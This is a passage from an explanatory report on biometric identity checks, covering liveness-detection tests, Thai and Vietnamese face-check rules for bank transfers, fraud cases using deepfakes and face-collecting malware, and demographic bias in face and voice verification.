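The main rounds used good light, or pictures taken under staff supervision. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive products without those advantages. The team, from the department and its test laboratory, photographed 634 volunteers with three models of phone. The vendors had set their products to refuse about 1% of genuine users.

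In the first condition, a staff member guided each volunteer under office lighting. In the second, a staff member helped in very dim light. In the third, the volunteer took the picture alone in normal light, with an app that decided when to capture it. The table gives the average refusal rate across all products and phones, and the number of products whose refusal rate stayed below 3% on every phone.

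| Condition | Genuine users refused, average | Products below 3% on every phone |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff help | 4% | 7 of 9 |
| Dim light, staff help | 14% | 1 of 9 |
| Normal light, no staff help | 8% | 4 of 9 |

Refusal rates differed widely between phones, which the averages do not show. In dim light, one product refused 66% of volunteers on an iPhone 14 but only 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. It refused nobody in office light on any phone. Two other products failed the 3% benchmark even in office light, despite having a target of 1%.

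A phone owner who approves an agent's payment from bed is closer to the second or third condition than to the first. Howard and colleagues didn't test attacks, so their results don't show whether fakes pass more easily in the dark. But a company whose customers complain about refusals at night could easily loosen the threshold, which would let more fakes through at all hours.

### What an ISO/IEC 30107-3 result certifies

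Both NIST and Homeland Security use the measures in ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. The standard defines the rates at which a system accepts attacks and refuses genuine users, and it sets rules for testing and reporting. It doesn't set a pass mark, so "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" means that a laboratory followed the method, and a buyer still has to ask for the result. If a certificate implies a pass mark, that mark comes from a separate scheme such as FIDO's, which has ceilings of 7% and 15%.

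Each result applies to one version of a product, on particular devices, against particular types of fake. Results can vary greatly with the type of fake, as with the ID R&D algorithm that detected every photo but missed 42% of two other types. Each result should also be read alongside the rate at which the product refuses genuine users, because a product that refused everybody would stop every attack.

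The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 independent attempts with a mask and every one fails. A product that really accepts 3% of such masks would still get that perfect result about one time in 20:

0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048, or 4.8%

One hundred failed attempts are good evidence that the product accepts fewer than 10% of these masks, but weak evidence that it accepts fewer than 1% or 2%. The difference between 0% and 2% matters when the check allows an attacker several tries.

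ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only fakes shown to a sensor, so it excludes injection attacks. In an injection attack, an attacker might use a virtual camera, which is software that other programs treat as a real camera. Ngan and colleagues warn that virtual and real cameras are hard to tell apart on personal devices. A product with an excellent result under the standard can therefore have no defence against injection.

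Newer documents address that gap. CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification, gives laboratories a way to test how often defences against injected data fail, and ISO/IEC 25456 covers the same subject at the international level. NIST's SP 800-63-4 guidelines complement such tests by placing duties on the services that use these products, such as a rule on sensor authentication. These duties make it more likely that a service has the defences at all.

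### Deepfakes against commercial services in 2022

The best-known study of deepfakes and liveness detection, *Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022), is now mostly of historical interest. It examined services that leading cloud companies sold to app developers, covering passive checks of photos and videos and checks in which the user had to speak digits or perform movements. The hypothetical attacker had one photo of the victim and no inside knowledge of the service.

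Most of the services had no deepfake detection. Where it existed, it was erratic and sometimes caught polished fakes while missing crude ones. Asking for random digits or movements added little security. One company advertised lip-movement checks, but its service accepted videos in which the lips didn't move. Most of the apps the researchers tried, all of which used these services, were also vulnerable. The companies confirmed the findings, and one announced that it was joining a project on deepfake detection.

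The study's "up to 70%" figure is how much a refined version of the attack improved on the ordinary version, not the share of deepfakes that the services accepted. Li and colleagues measured that share separately as the overall evasion rate, which counts a fake only if it passes the liveness test, any deepfake detector and the face comparison. This rate is more useful to a bank than a liveness score alone, because a thief can't use a deepfake that looks alive but doesn't resemble the customer.

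### A 2026 test of live face swaps

Face-swap software can now replace a person's face during a live video, so the fake face moves when its operator does. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested their own liveness system against two such programs, injecting the altered video in place of the camera's. Six volunteers took part in 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks, which used 24 other people's faces. The system asked for a random series of actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye, while a deepfake detector examined the video. The detector's developers hadn't trained it on either program.

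The system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and refused four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true rate of accepting attacks could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 10%, and the true rate of refusing genuine sessions from about 3% to 26%. These ranges are too narrow because they were calculated as if the sessions were independent, when they came from only six people.

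The researchers also excluded sessions that timed out and didn't record how many there were. If many of these were attacks, the system stopped a larger share of attacks than the 2.8% implies. If many were genuine, it refused a larger share of real people than the 11.1% implies.

The study's better evidence is that the detector distinguished attacks from genuine sessions more accurately when it used the prompted movements. Given one of each, it would rate the attack as more suspicious 50% of the time by guessing. It did so 87.8% of the time when the person held still and 98.8% of the time when it averaged its scores over the prompted movements.

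This result and the 2022 finding that random movements add little seem to conflict because the two studies used movement for different purposes. The older services mainly checked that the person had performed the right action, which a live face swap can do. Firc and colleagues also used the action to strain the face-swap software, making its mistakes easier to detect.

The choice of movement seems to matter, though the study was too small to rank movements reliably. Head turns produced some of the highest detection scores, and facial expressions made no clear difference. Against one face-swap program, the detector scored 84% when the person covered part of their face, down from 91% when they held still. A feature in that program designed to cope with objects in front of the face may have caused the drop, but the researchers didn't test the program with the feature off. A company that chose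 its prompts to defeat the face-swap software of a few years ago may now be asking customers to make gestures that help attackers.

Response time also helped distinguish genuine sessions from face swaps. People in genuine sessions typically took 3.1 seconds to complete an action, compared with 4.0 and 3.6 seconds for the two face-swap programs. Response time alone identified sessions correctly 73.2% of the time, which is too inaccurate to decide a case but useful alongside the detector. The face-swap software caused part of the delay, so the gap will vary with the attacker's equipment.

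All these figures describe a university prototype, which may be better or worse than the liveness test in a banking app.

### Attempts and successes

Companies that sell fraud detection often publish how many attacks they have recorded and how fast the number is growing. These counts help show how active attackers are, but people often quote them as if they measured how often attacks succeed. For example, the twentyfold rise in synthetic voice attacks that ABA Banking Journal reported for 2024 would be the same whether banks had stopped nearly all the attacks or hardly any.

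A company's count can even rise because its product has improved. If attackers make N attempts and the product accepts a share a of them, then:

attacks the company detects = N × (1 − a)

attacks that succeed = N × a

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a year and an upgrade cuts the acceptance rate from 20% to 5%. Detected attacks rise from 8,000 to 9,500, which the company can announce as a 19% increase, while successful attacks fall from 2,000 to 500. The company may never learn about those 500 unless the victims complain.

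False alarms can inflate the count much further. If the same product also checks a million genuine customers and refuses 3% of them, the benchmark in Homeland Security's 2024 round, that adds 30,000 refusals. A company that counted every refusal as an attack would report 39,500 attacks, but about three quarters of those refusals would be of genuine customers.

Paravision's 1.7% is the share of prepared attacks that passed the laboratory test, so it doesn't mean that 1.7% of customers will lose money. To estimate thefts, a bank needs to know how many attacks it faces, what share pass the liveness test, and what share of those also match the customer's face. For example, if a bank faced 10,000 attacks, 5% passed the liveness test and 60% of those matched the customer's face, 300 would get through the face check.

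## Face checks for bank transfers and government accounts

Since 2023 in Thailand and 2024 in Vietnam, banks have had to check a customer's face before sending a large transfer from a phone. These rules are the closest large-scale precedent for requiring a face check before an action, with tens of millions of accounts enrolled in Vietnam alone. Criminals have bypassed face checks using synthetic video and malware that collects faces, and they still trick customers out of large sums. Vietnamese officials credit their rule with reducing fraud, but a fall in one kind of fraud can mean that criminals have switched to another.

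### The Thai and Vietnamese rules

The Bank of Thailand, the country's central bank, announced its rule in March 2023 and gave banks until June to comply, though The Pattaya News reported that a government spokesperson later gave July as the start. Banks already had to scan faces when customers opened accounts through their apps, according to *Mobile banking security rules toughened* (Banchongduang, 2023). Most reports describe the new requirement as a face scan, but The Nation's *Central bank turns to biometrics to battle online scams* (2023) mentioned fingerprints as an alternative.

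The State Bank of Vietnam's Decision 2345, which took effect on July 1, 2024, set much lower thresholds. The table combines the Vietnamese amounts from VietNamNet with the Thai ones, which the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins also gives in dollars.

| What triggers a face check | Thailand | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| One transfer | Over 50,000 baht (about $1,490) | VND10 million (about $392) |
| Total transfers in a day | Over 200,000 baht (about $5,960) | Over VND20 million (about $784) |
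| Other events | Raising the transfer limit above 50,000 baht | First transaction in the app, or on a different device |

The builder's $900 payment would need a face check in Vietnam but not in Thailand. For an agent that pays many small bills, the daily total would matter more than the limit on a single transfer.

Both central banks presented the check as a defence against fraud. According to The Thaiger's *Bank of Thailand announces new biometric scans for mobile banking*, Thailand's governor said he chose 50,000 baht because fraudsters often target that amount, and conceded that the check might inconvenience customers. Nguyen reported in *Biometric authentication required for transfers exceeding VND10 million from July* that Vietnam's rule followed a series of cases in which large sums vanished from accounts. A one-time password is still enough for transfers below Vietnam's thresholds.

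A threshold limits how much a thief can take without passing the face check. Someone who has a customer's password and one-time codes could take up to about $784 a day in Vietnam and $5,960 in Thailand, more than seven times as much. In return, Thai customers go through fewer face checks. Bangkok Bank now lets customers set their own threshold, so a cautious customer can require a face check for smaller payments.

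The Vietnamese rule also specifies the face data that banks must check against, which may come from the chip in the customer's national identity card or from the customer's state electronic identity account, according to LuatVietnam's *Decision 2345/QD-NHNN 2023 methods to ensure secure online payments* (2023). Ordinary phone checks accept whoever enrolled a face during set-up. Under the Vietnamese rule, a thief who takes over an account can't simply enrol his own face, because the state already holds the owner's. But every bank then uses the same official face as its reference, which makes a good copy of it more valuable.

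### Malware that collected faces

In October 2023 the security company Group-IB reported on GoldDigger, a Trojan (malware disguised as a legitimate app) that targeted people in Vietnam, and suggested it would spread to other countries. Less than a month later, the company found a related iPhone Trojan aimed at Thailand, according to its *Gold Rush is back to APAC*. Group-IB named the new Trojan GoldPickaxe and also found an Android version. GoldPickaxe collected victims' face data.

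GoldPickaxe appeared in Thailand a few months after the Thai rule began, which fits the idea that criminals wanted face scans because banks had started asking for them. The timing is only weak evidence, since the criminals were already expanding across the region.

Group-IB also describes a theft in Vietnam that became public in February 2024. The victim followed a malicious app's instructions, including a face scan, and criminals then withdrew more than $40,000. The scan was one of several steps, so it's unclear how much it contributed to the theft, but the case shows that criminals were collecting face scans in Vietnam months before Decision 2345 took effect.

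A liveness test does little to stop criminals from recording a victim's face, because the person in front of the camera is real and cooperating. It can help only later, when the criminals use what they recorded to try to pass a bank's face check. In laboratory tests, products have differed enormously in how many fakes they accept.

GoldPickaxe is still in use. In July 2026, the Bangladeshi government security team BGD e-GOV CIRT warned banks, mobile payment companies and digital identity operators of its "active resurgence" (*GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe*, 2026). The team attributed the malware to a group called GoldFactory and described a more advanced Android version.

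### Paid account holders in Vietnam

In the best-documented Vietnamese case, a gambling ring faked the faces of people it had hired, not of victims. These people opened bank accounts, and gamblers paid their stakes into them, according to Việt Nam News' *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering*. A member of the ring in Taiwan then moved the money between accounts to hide its origin. When a transfer reached VND10 million and the bank asked for a face check, the ring used an AI-generated video of the account holder.

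Police in Thai Binh province froze more than 500 accounts and estimated that the alleged ring had laundered over VND200 billion ($7.84 million) a month. MLex reported that 21 people faced gambling and money laundering charges, and that the police called the method a first for Vietnam.

News reports differ on what the largest figure measures. Việt Nam News gave VND1 trillion ($39.2 million) as the amount laundered between September 2024 and April 2025, while VOV's *First AI-driven gambling ring worth over VND1 trillion busted in Vietnam* gave it as the total gambled. Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder $39M* describes 14 arrests by police in another province, Ninh Binh, and also gives a total of VND1 trillion. That may be a different ring, but adding the two totals could count the same money twice.

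The case is unusual because the face comparison gave the right answer. The video did show the account holder, who had agreed to let the ring use the account, and only the evidence of a live person was false. A face check on transfers can stop a thief from emptying somebody else's account. It can also make renting out an account less practical, because the holder has to be present for every large payment, and this is the protection the ring defeated. A better liveness test might have stopped the ring, but a stricter face comparison would not have.

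The police figures also don't measure how often the videos worked. Moving VND200 billion a month in transfers of exactly VND10 million would take 20,000 transfers, but the ring may have made fewer, larger ones, and the banks may have refused many other attempts.

More Vietnamese cases followed in 2026. The OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam* (2026) describes a group that used face-spoofing software to access and trade more than 1,000 accounts. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, so some details are uncertain, including whether the account holders were victims or had sold their accounts.

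Police in Ha Tinh province broke up another laundering service that had moved over VND1 trillion through 266 accounts in just over two months, according to VnEconomy (2026). They also seized 266 phones that the ring used only for laundering. The ring therefore appears to have used one phone per account, which would make sense if banks ask for extra checks whenever a customer changes device. If so, the checks cost the ring the price of one phone for each account, which handled about $143,000 on average.

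### Government accounts in Brazil and China

A government login can be worth more to a thief than a bank login because it opens more than one service. Brazil's gov.br accounts give access to thousands of services. On May 13, 2025, the Brazilian Federal Police launched Operation Face Off against a group suspected of using faked faces to get into these accounts. Police had five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants across nine states, according to Brownpipe's *Operação policial mira grupo que burlava biometria facial no Gov.br*, a summary of the police announcement. The police said the suspects simulated other people's facial features and gained full control of their accounts.

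The security consultant Souza Júnior (2025) reports in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* that the group got into about 3,000 accounts. It claimed money left by people who had died and took out loans in living people's names through Meu INSS, the social security institute's app. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025) adds that the group used altered images, manipulated videos and realistic masks. Neither article gives the total amount stolen. The warrants mean that a judge found grounds for an investigation, which takes less evidence than proving that the group used a fake face to enter every one of the 3,000 accounts.

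The claims in dead people's names show a fault in policy as well as in liveness detection. A service that checked its accounts against death records could have refused those claims without analysing any images.

In 2025 Brazil's social security institute made a face check mandatory for unlocking benefits and taking out payroll loans, which borrowers repay through deductions from their benefits or wages. According to a text published by the Senado Federal, the user logs in through gov.br, the app captures a new image with a liveness test, and the system compares the face. Checking again at the time of the loan is better than relying on the login alone, but the second check adds little if a fake that passes the first is likely to pass it too.

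Brazilian banks have faced similar attacks. In October 2024, police in the Federal District acted against a gang that had made more than 550 attempts to break into customers' bank accounts, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios. The banks' internal audits stopped most of the frauds. The gang used leaked personal data and deepfakes to open accounts in victims' names and to register phones as the victims' own. It moved an estimated R$110 million, but that figure includes laundered money from various sources, so it doesn't measure customers' losses.

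In an earlier, comparable case in China, two people began a tax fraud scheme in 2018 and were later prosecuted in Shanghai, according to ID Tech's *Fraudsters Use Deepfake Biometrics to Hack China's Taxation System*. Prosecutors said the criminals bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market and used manipulated versions of the photographs to deceive the tax platform's identity check, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. Their shell company then issued false tax invoices to clients.

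The invoices had a face value of 500 million yuan, about $76 million, and the tax the state lost would be some fraction of that. The same newspaper put the criminals' own gain at millions of yuan. The face check protected the company's registration, and each later invoice relied on that check. The Thai and Vietnamese rules are stronger in this respect because they require a new check for each large transfer.

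### Whether fraud fell or moved

In September 2024, almost three months after the Vietnamese rule took effect, the State Bank's payments director, Pham Anh Tuan, said the rule had helped significantly to curb online fraud. Doanh nghiệp Hội nhập's *Significant drop in fraud cases following nearly three months of biometric authentication* (2024) attributes the claim to banks' statistics and reports that the checks had deterred criminals from using personal accounts to move money. The official was in a position to know, but he was judging his own institution's policy very early. Police say the Thai Binh ring began laundering money in September 2024 too.

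The early months of such a rule are also a poor guide to its lasting effect. *26.3 mln banking account owners completing biometric verification* (Tuấn Khang, 2024) reported that about 26.3 million account owners had enrolled by July 22. By late September, about 38 million accounts had face data. Until customers enrolled, they could not make large transfers from their phones, and neither could anyone who had stolen their passwords. Some of the early fall in fraud may therefore have come from a temporary fall in all large transfers.

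Thailand's central bank introduced face checks along with several other measures, so even a large fall in Thai fraud after mid-2023 could not be credited to face checks alone. Banks also had to stop sending text messages and emails with links that asked for personal details, notify customers of every mobile transaction and report suspicious ones to the anti-money-laundering office, according to Thai PBS World's *Thai Central Bank issues new measures to deal with online banking scams*.

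Separate figures for each kind of loss are needed to tell whether a rule reduced fraud or moved it. In an invented example, customers lose $60 million a month to thieves who break into their accounts and $40 million to fraudsters who persuade them to send money themselves. After the rule takes effect, break-in losses fall to $20 million and persuasion losses rise to $65 million. A bank that counts only break-ins can report a two-thirds fall, but total losses have fallen by only 15%, from $100 million to $85 million, because $25 million of the $40 million saving has shifted to the other kind of fraud.

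Data on the size of each fraudulent transfer would also help separate the effect of the Thai rule from that of the other measures. If criminals had responded to the rule by taking smaller amounts, fraud would have fallen above 50,000 baht and risen just below it. If fraud fell on both sides of the threshold, one of the other measures would be a more likely cause.

Large thefts continued after the Vietnamese rule took effect. In 2025, a ring posing as police officers stole over VND160 billion ($6 million) from nearly 400 people by tricking them into installing a fake version of VNeID, the state identity app, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Nearly 400 Vietnamese lose over $6mn in Cambodia-based fake police scam* (2025). The average loss was about VND400 million, 40 times the amount that triggers a face check. Stealing that much while staying below the daily threshold would take about 20 days per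 victim, so someone probably passed a face check for many of these transfers. A frightened victim who believed he was talking to the police could have done so with his own face.

Thai regulators have also gone beyond the face check. By January 2025 the central bank was planning to stop certain groups, such as teenagers and the elderly, from transferring more than 50,000 baht a day, according to Đại biểu Nhân dân's *Thailand plans to improve mobile banking security measures* (2025). Unlike a face check, a cap limits losses even when the real owner has been deceived into making the transfer. Draft standards from 2026 keep the original thresholds, and Tilleke & Gibbins reports that they would also require anti-spoofing technology and make banking apps block remote-access software. These additions suggest that regulators consider a matching face too little evidence for a large transfer.

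It seems most likely that face checks stopped many thefts by people who had only a password and a code, and that some of the criminals moved on to faked faces, rented accounts and deception. How much money the rules saved overall is much less certain. The police cases can't settle this because they show which methods worked but leave out the thieves who gave up.

### Replacing a stolen face

Customers can't change their faces after a leak or use a different one for each bank, as they can with passwords. Changing a leaked password takes a minute and makes the thief's copy useless. The people whose faces GoldPickaxe collected in 2023 still use the same faces at every bank and government office that asks for a face check.

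The harm depends on whether the thief took a face template or a video of the customer. A face template is the set of numbers that software extracts from a face, the counterpart of a voiceprint. Some systems scramble each template with a replaceable key, so that a bank can cancel a stolen template and make a new one from the same face. Cancelling the template doesn't help against a stolen video, because the bank's software can extract matching numbers from the video whichever key the bank uses. The remaining defence is to detect that the video is a recording or a fake, and the bank has to keep doing so for as long as the customer looks roughly the same.

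On-device matching limits the damage in two ways. The phone stores the face template in protected hardware, makes the comparison itself, and sends the bank only a message that the check succeeded, signed with a secret key stored on that phone. A thief who breaks into the bank's servers therefore finds no faces to steal. A video stolen elsewhere is also of little use from another phone, because the bank requires a signature from the customer's own. The thief needs both the customer's phone and a fake that works on its sensor, which is difficult to arrange for thousands of victims. If the phone is lost, the bank can cancel its key and register a new one, much like replacing a password.

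On-device matching is only as secure as the procedure for registering a new phone. If a bank accepts a remote face check for registration, a criminal could use a stolen video of the owner to register another phone. The gang in Brazil's Federal District used deepfakes for this purpose. On-device matching also can't help when malware or a fraudster tricks the owner into approving a transfer on the registered phone.

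The phone also cannot confirm that the person enrolled on it legally owns the bank account. This is a good reason for Vietnam to compare faces with an official record, particularly when criminals rent accounts. A bank could compare the customer's face with that record when they register a phone, then rely on on-device matching for later transfers. The bank would handle the customer's face data far less often, but it would lose a chance to notice that someone else had taken over the account.

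Some people are missing from the records that face checks use. MPF's *Recomendação 10/2026* (2026), issued by Brazil's federal prosecutors, quotes a complaint from a foreign resident who could not unlock a payroll loan. According to the complaint, the Federal Police held foreign residents' biometric data, but neither gov.br nor the social security system was connected to that database. Lowering the match threshold would not have helped, because the software had no stored face to compare with the new one.

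## Wrongful refusals in courier face checks and a US identity study

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, started working for Uber Eats in November 2019. At first the app did not regularly ask him for selfies, but it later asked more often and checked them with Microsoft face recognition software. In 2021 Uber told him it would remove his account because of "continued mismatches", according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. Couriers need the account to get work, so he lost his Uber Eats income.

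Manjang went to an employment tribunal in October 2021, claiming indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and his union helped pay for the case, according to EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim*, reported that Uber Eats asked the tribunal to strike out the claim. The judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that ruling in September 2023. The two sides settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024, eight months before the final hearing. Uber has reinstated Manjang, and he still delivers for Uber Eats.

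Uber told the BBC that its check keeps users safe and includes "robust human review" so that software alone does not decide anyone's livelihood. But at the tribunal, the company blamed human error and argued that the error was unrelated to Manjang's race, according to the law firm BCLP's newsletter, *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024). If that is right, the human review failed in a situation it was meant to handle.

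The case was settled, so no tribunal ruled on whether the software was biased. Microsoft had previously admitted that its face recognition worked less well for people from ethnic minorities, which makes bias plausible. But one man's mismatches can't prove bias, because a poor stored photo or a bad phone camera could also have caused them. Testing for bias requires many people from different groups, all using the same products.

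### Five identity products and 3,991 volunteers

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government login service Login.gov, has carried out such a test. In 2022 it declined to use face recognition for the time being because major commercial products wrongly rejected Black people too often, according to Biometric Update's *GSA finds ‘bias’ in facial recognition errors, plans tests but no deployment*. It then studied remote identity proofing, a one-time check that links an account to a real person, usually with an ID document and a selfie.

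In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people between August 2023 and April 2024. Each person used their own phone to photograph an ID card and take a selfie for each product, in random order. The researchers counted every rejection of a genuine person, whether the cause was a blurred document, the liveness test or the face comparison, so the rejection rates cover much more than the face software's false non-match rate.

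GSA gave the products code names. The table shows how often each product wrongly rejected people, and the range of group rates that the researchers treated as no different from the average.

| Product | Genuine people rejected | Range treated as equal | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less often |
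| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black people and people with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None reported |

Dingo therefore rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants, compared with 15.8% of participants overall. The researchers called only Marmot and Badger equitable across all groups.

Calling Badger "equitable" is generous, because it could have rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another and still passed. Fatima and colleagues set each range by resampling their participants 1,000 times to estimate how far a group's rate might vary by chance, and the range is wide for small groups. Only 576 participants were in the group with the darkest skin, and the researchers note that Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all came close to the upper limit for them. Four of the five products therefore leaned toward rejecting this group more often. The same people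 used all the products, though, so a shared cause such as poor light at home could explain the whole pattern.

The true overall rates could be higher or lower than the study found. It left out people who gave up partway, who probably found the process harder than those who finished. But it didn't tell participants whether they had passed, and in a real service some of those rejected would have tried again and succeeded. The results don't include how many fraudsters each product let through, so we can't tell whether Marmot's low rejection rate comes with weaker security.

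GSA hasn't revealed which company made which product. Its privacy assessment mentioned Incode, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, Jumio, Socure and TransUnion, according to Government Executive (2023). Biometric Update's *GSA biometrics evaluation raises scope and purpose questions ahead of pilot* adds a sixth, red violet. It also quotes Jay Meier of FaceTec, a face verification company, who objected that GSA "is not a testing authority" and had chosen firms that assemble identity services over firms that make biometric software. That would be a good objection if the study compared algorithms, but it makes sense for a study of what happens to the public to test the assembled services people use.

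Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that GSA described the 2024 figures as preliminary and planned a final report analysing every step of the process. That analysis could help show how to fix Dingo. If the document photo caused most of the extra rejections of Black participants, better face recognition would barely help them.

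### Shut out, or easier to impersonate

The GSA study measured only wrongful refusals, which shut people out. A face check can also wrongly accept strangers more often for some groups than for others, which makes people in those groups easier to impersonate. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), a study of voice systems, classifies wrongful refusals as a risk of exclusion and false matches as a security risk.

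The two errors have different causes. Wrongful refusals depend heavily on picture quality, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at a bad angle. False matches occur even with perfect photographs, when the software gives two strangers from one group higher similarity scores than two strangers from another, perhaps because its training data contained too few faces from the first group. Better lighting would therefore help with wrongful refusals but wouldn't prevent most false matches.

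In 2019 NIST compared nearly 200 algorithms using more than 18 million images. It found higher false match rates among women, East Asians, Africans, the old and the very young, though the differences varied greatly in size between algorithms. *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 presentation by NIST's Patrick Grother, gives newer figures for a March 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics. These figures are based on one threshold for everybody and comparisons between strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

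| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20–35 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | About 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | About 1 in 72 |

The rate for the Nigerian women is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men and about 140 times the one in 10,000 that NIST's own guidelines allow for any group. A random thief would usually differ from the owner in age, sex or origin, so most strangers would succeed far less often than this. The danger comes from people who resemble the owner, and an elderly woman's phone may well be within reach of other elderly women from the same country, such as a sister or a friend at church. Apple puts the rate for Face ID at about one in a million, but warns that false matches are more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

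Grother's figures on missed matches show a different pattern: accuracy was best for people between 30 and 60, and men were generally easier to recognise than women, except in their teens. The figures come from searches of a database of 1.6 million people, which are harder than checking one claimed identity, but they still show who is difficult to recognise. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males when the stored photo had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. An identity check that compares a selfie with an old document may therefore be particularly likely to wrongly reject young adults.

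### How one threshold refuses people unequally

An invented example shows how both errors can fall on the same group. Suppose that in group A, as in the earlier phone example, owners average 90 against their own stored faces and strangers average 40. In group B, the camera captures faces less clearly, so owners average 85. The software also rates group B's faces as more alike, so strangers within the group average 45. All scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10.

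| Threshold | A: strangers accepted | B: strangers accepted | A: owners refused | B: owners refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 75 | 0.02% | 0.13% | 6.7% | 15.9% |

At a threshold of 70, the system refuses owners in group B three times as often as owners in group A. If group B makes up a tenth of all users, the overall refusal rate is 2.7%, which would meet Homeland Security's 3% benchmark, so a company that checked only the overall rate would miss the difference between the groups.

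Strangers in group B also pass the check nearly five times as often. Raising the threshold to 75 gives group B the protection against impersonation that group A had before, but it burdens group B more than anyone else, because the system then refuses almost one in six of that group's own members.

*Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive thresholding* (Jain and Wang, 2021) proposes a different threshold for each sex or age group, which NIST considers infeasible for government services. In the example, this would spare group A the extra refusals, since its threshold could stay at 70. Group B would still have a problem, because a threshold of 65 would cut its refusals to 2.3% but let in 2.3% of its strangers, about 17 times group A's rate. The system would also have to look up each customer's group in its records or infer it from a face or voice.

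### Accents, sex and age in speaker verification

Studies of voice checks seem to contradict each other about accents. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Automated Speaker Verification in Alzheimer's Disease* (2023) reports an equal error rate of 2.01% for non-native English speakers in clinical trials, lower than the 2.97% for native speakers. It also found slightly more errors for people over 70. *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents* (2022) tested calibration, which is how consistently a given score indicates the same likelihood of a match for everyone. It found that calibration was much worse for most non-native accents in every system it tested.

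Both results can be true. An equal error rate for one group is calculated at a threshold chosen for that group, so it measures only how well the software tells the group's members apart. A bank applies one threshold to all its callers. If the scores for Vietnamese speakers of English all run ten points lower than those for native speakers, the bank will refuse too many of the Vietnamese speakers even if the software tells them apart well.

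*Fair-Gate* (Qu, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice check trained to reduce differences between the sexes. At a shared threshold that accepted about 1% of strangers, it refused about 3.8% of genuine men and 4.5% of genuine women. (The paper's table lists these as false match rates, but its column labels appear to be swapped, since the researchers had fixed the false match rate at 1%.) On an index where zero means equal treatment, the new method scored better than a standard system in two large tests (0.05 against 0.11, and 0.07 against 0.10) but worse in the smallest test, which had 40 speakers (0.26 against 0.16).

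The largest recent comparison, *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent advantage for either sex. Averaged over 12 speech models, equal error rates were 11.0% for native English speakers and between 15.9% and 18.2% for speakers with six other first languages, but the native and non-native recordings came from different collections, so accent may not explain the difference. People with dysarthria, a condition that impairs speech, had error rates of 30% to 33%, compared with 32% for speakers without it. Error rates this high in both groups make it hard to tell whether dysarthria affects accuracy. Five of the 12 models had no specific training for speaker verification, which raises all these averages, and Kamel and colleagues caution that they did not test fairness at a shared threshold.

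In the same study, being calm at enrolment and frightened on the later call made a larger difference. With actors' recordings, the average error was 8.3% when both samples were neutral and 25.6% when the first was neutral and the second fearful. A bank's voice check may therefore be most likely to refuse customers who call in a panic about a theft.

### Liveness tests, skin tone and disability

There is less evidence on how liveness detection varies by skin tone. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found higher error rates for people with darker skin, and attributes the errors to a shortage of training images and to dark skin reflecting less light. Some software uses fine skin texture to tell a face from a printed photo, and that texture is harder to see in an underexposed picture. Dim light more than tripled the average refusal rate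 in Homeland Security's test of nine products, so the gap between skin tones may be widest at night.

According to Biometric Update, Idemia announced that its liveness product had caught every fake in each sex, race and skin tone group in the department's 2024 test. That is a good result for preventing impersonation, but it doesn't show that the product accepted genuine people from each group equally often, which matters to someone trying to approve a payment.

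Published tests by race and sex usually leave out disability altogether. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) notes that some disabled people struggle to hold a steady pose or line up their face with a camera, and that age estimation may fail more often for people with facial paralysis or unusual features. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, examined 219 Reddit posts and interviewed blind and low-vision people about US government identity checks. (The paper gives the number of interviewees as both 16 and 13.)

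One interviewee repeatedly uploaded photographs of her ID without success and could no longer see her benefit letters online. Another steadied his phone at elbow height, took the picture, and used text recognition software to check that he had photographed the correct side. Others had trouble before they reached the camera step. One had to leave the login page to get an emailed code, but had to start again when she returned and then received a different code.

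There were too few interviews to show how common these failures are, but better face matching would not remove one cause found in them. A blind person may never manage to take a picture that the software will accept for comparison. A false non-match rate based only on completed comparisons would leave out everyone this happens to.

### The claim that the best algorithms have closed the gap

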